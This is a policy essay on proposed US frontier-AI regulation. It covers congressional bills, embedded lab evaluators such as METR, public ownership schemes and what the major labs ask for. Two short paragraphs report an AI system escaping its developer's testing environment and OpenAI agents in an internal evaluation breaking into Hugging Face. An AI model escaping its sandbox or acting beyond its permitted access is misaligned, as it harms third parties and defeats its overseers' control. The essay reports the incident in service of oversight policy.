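| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Use inside the company or release outside it | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary may block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

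None of these bills is law. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

FRONTIER shows how fast the politics moved. It grew out of a June discussion draft that covered companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced FRONTIER on July 23 with Trahan as a cosponsor. Its duties varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July version would have overridden state laws on frontier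 AI, but Trahan's revision dropped that provision. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

In a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Rep. Erin Houchin linked the July bill to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. She was apparently referring to the OpenAI episode that ended in the Hugging Face break-in. The accident helped the argument for the bill but didn't prompt it, since the draft was already a month old.

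A license to release a model might not have prevented that break-in, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering such a case because it applies to models that a company uses internally. Its drafters would still have to decide whether a safety test counts as use. If it doesn't, a lab could run hundreds of capable agents without approval as long as it called the work a test.

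The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. The June draft behind FRONTIER relied on civil penalties and injunctions instead, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Penalties go to the government, while liability payments go to the victim and grow with the damage. Liability could also spare someone in Hugging Face's position an argument over what the developer should have foreseen. Congress adopted a weaker version of this liability for burst steamboat boilers in 1838 and dropped it in 1852.

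The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could use this to ban fully automated AI research. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If training efficiency improves fourfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train when the act passes will take an eighth as many, about 1.3 × 10²⁵, when those rules take effect.

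### Examiners already inside the labs

Two labs have let in outside evaluators without waiting for Congress to act. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic compared six METR staff members to resident bank examiners. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally.

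| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Resident bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Company's agreement | Company's agreements | Federal law |
| Access | Like an employee's | Within an agreed scope | Any record or employee |
| Reports | METR publishes; Anthropic can't veto but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Confidential |
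| If the company won't fix a problem | Public criticism | Public criticism | Orders, fines, removal of managers, closure |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish, so METR's terms are the best case.

Unlike bank examiners, the assessors can tell the public what they found. Bank regulators keep examination reports secret partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. AI companies don't face that danger, so there is less reason to keep an examiner's conclusions from customers, although some details could help an attacker or a competitor.

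The assessors have no right to be in the labs. A bank can't remove its examiners after an unwelcome report, while a lab could let an agreement lapse or narrow its scope. The assessors also have no legal standard to measure a lab against, and no agency must act on what they find. A bank examiner can include a trade secret in a confidential report to officials who have power over the bank, but when Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the pace of its research, no official had a right to see the redacted material.

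Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that independent monitors are among the most promising ideas but that only a law can put them in every company. A law could also settle who chooses them. Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors to companies at random, which would remove an assessor's incentive to please the next client. METR now works inside both labs, which helps it compare them. But so few organizations are qualified that a lab or regulator that wanted to replace one may not find another.

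### Public ownership and a state-led project

Under public ownership, the government would own the labs instead of placing examiners in them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence in November 2024. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by about 2028, because no startup could protect it from hostile states. The commission proposed long-term government contracts, and Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. Neither wanted officials simply to confiscate the labs.

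Belfield proposed an international version in a paper dated September 2024 and released in July 2025. The United States and its allies would train frontier models with the companies at a few sites with extensive security controls. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more as it succeeded, bring in the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Partners would join partly to get advanced chips. Belfield argues that such a project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one led by a large technology company or a single state.

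Fewer developers would mean less pressure to skip a test because a rival is about to release a model. A handful of sites that didn't serve the public from the same network would be easier to secure. A project that didn't depend on sales could pause without going bankrupt.

The argument from cost has held up less well. Belfield expected training compute to rise as much as 10,000-fold between GPT-4 and 2030, which would cost more than almost any company could afford. If growth had been steady, a model trained in 2026 would have needed about 50 times GPT-4's compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took less than five times GPT-4's compute. Belfield noted that major algorithmic improvements would make the proposals much less compelling. Total spending did grow as predicted, but private investors have so far been willing to pay for it.

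Under the steel seizure ruling, a president can't take over the labs without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation. At an illustrative price of ten times annualized revenue, Anthropic alone would cost $680 billion, based on its revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (17 × 4 × 10). The government could also lose money running the labs, as Britain did with its state telegraphs.

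A more serious objection to public ownership is that nobody could refuse the government. As a private company, Anthropic could reject a contract that might have allowed mass surveillance of Americans and take its complaint to court. A public laboratory would take orders from the officials who wanted the surveillance. The allies in Belfield's project might check one another, since no one government would control it, but each could still use the finished models at home. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also warns that a crash program to dominate AI could lead rivals to sabotage it.

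The government can also own part of a company without running it. In 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel as a passive investor, without a board seat. Under the bill described in *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the largest AI companies would make a one-time payment toward a public wealth fund. The fund is modeled on Alaska's oil fund, which paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. Paying that to 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion a year, more than the $300 billion that all six state funds hold. Such a fund could share AI's profits with the public, but it would not make AI models safer.

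### What the labs ask for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares what five large developers have published about how they want to be regulated. Anthropic wants a new agency that can test frontier models and block dangerous ones. Microsoft proposed in 2023 that the government license both powerful models and the data centers that train them.

OpenAI wants to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models, but doesn't address whether CAISI could halt a release. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government should test models because it has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private firm can match.

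Google wants an industry-funded organization under government supervision. Developers would certify their own models to the organization, and auditors would at first check whether a company had followed its own procedures. The plan resembles the railroads' Bureau of Explosives, which worked partly because a federal agency could make its rules binding. Meta rejects review before release. It would instead give the government technical staff and partly trained models during training, because it thinks the United States could lose its lead after a delay of even a month.

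Whether such a system could block a model's release depends on its details. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized one proposed framework that would require CAISI to test every frontier model but give it no power to block one. A developer could also release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. If the agency had enough staff for only two reviews a month, a third model that month could be released untested.

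Anthropic's position looked weaker after *Politico* published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. A spokesperson said the bill required testing, openness about the results, independent evaluation and strong security, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found that evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block a model, and the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The bill would also require the judge to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, but would not require weighing the harm of releasing the model.

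The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic had said publicly that it opposed this unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposals. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Critics of these proposals often suspect that the labs, like Theodore Vail's AT&T, want regulation to keep rivals out. Rules with a fixed cost do favor large companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but about 0.03 percent for Anthropic at its recent revenue rate.

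Most of the labs' requests don't fit the charge well. Revenue thresholds exempt small firms, and Anthropic says its proposal to lower the compute threshold would burden it more than most competitors. Its leaked draft would have made audits cheap and court orders rare for everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company feared being singled out by the government more than it feared weak rules for the industry. That fear was reasonable after the supply chain designation and the export directive, but a bill that addresses it by making any dangerous model hard to stop also protects the other labs.

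Microsoft's proposal to license data centers fits the charge better, because Microsoft rents out data centers and a new cloud company would need the government's permission before it could compete for the largest training runs. Such licensing could still be justified on safety grounds, since a data center is easier to inspect than a model. To reduce existing owners' advantage, Congress could require the regulator to license every applicant that meets published conditions, as New York did for banks in 1838.
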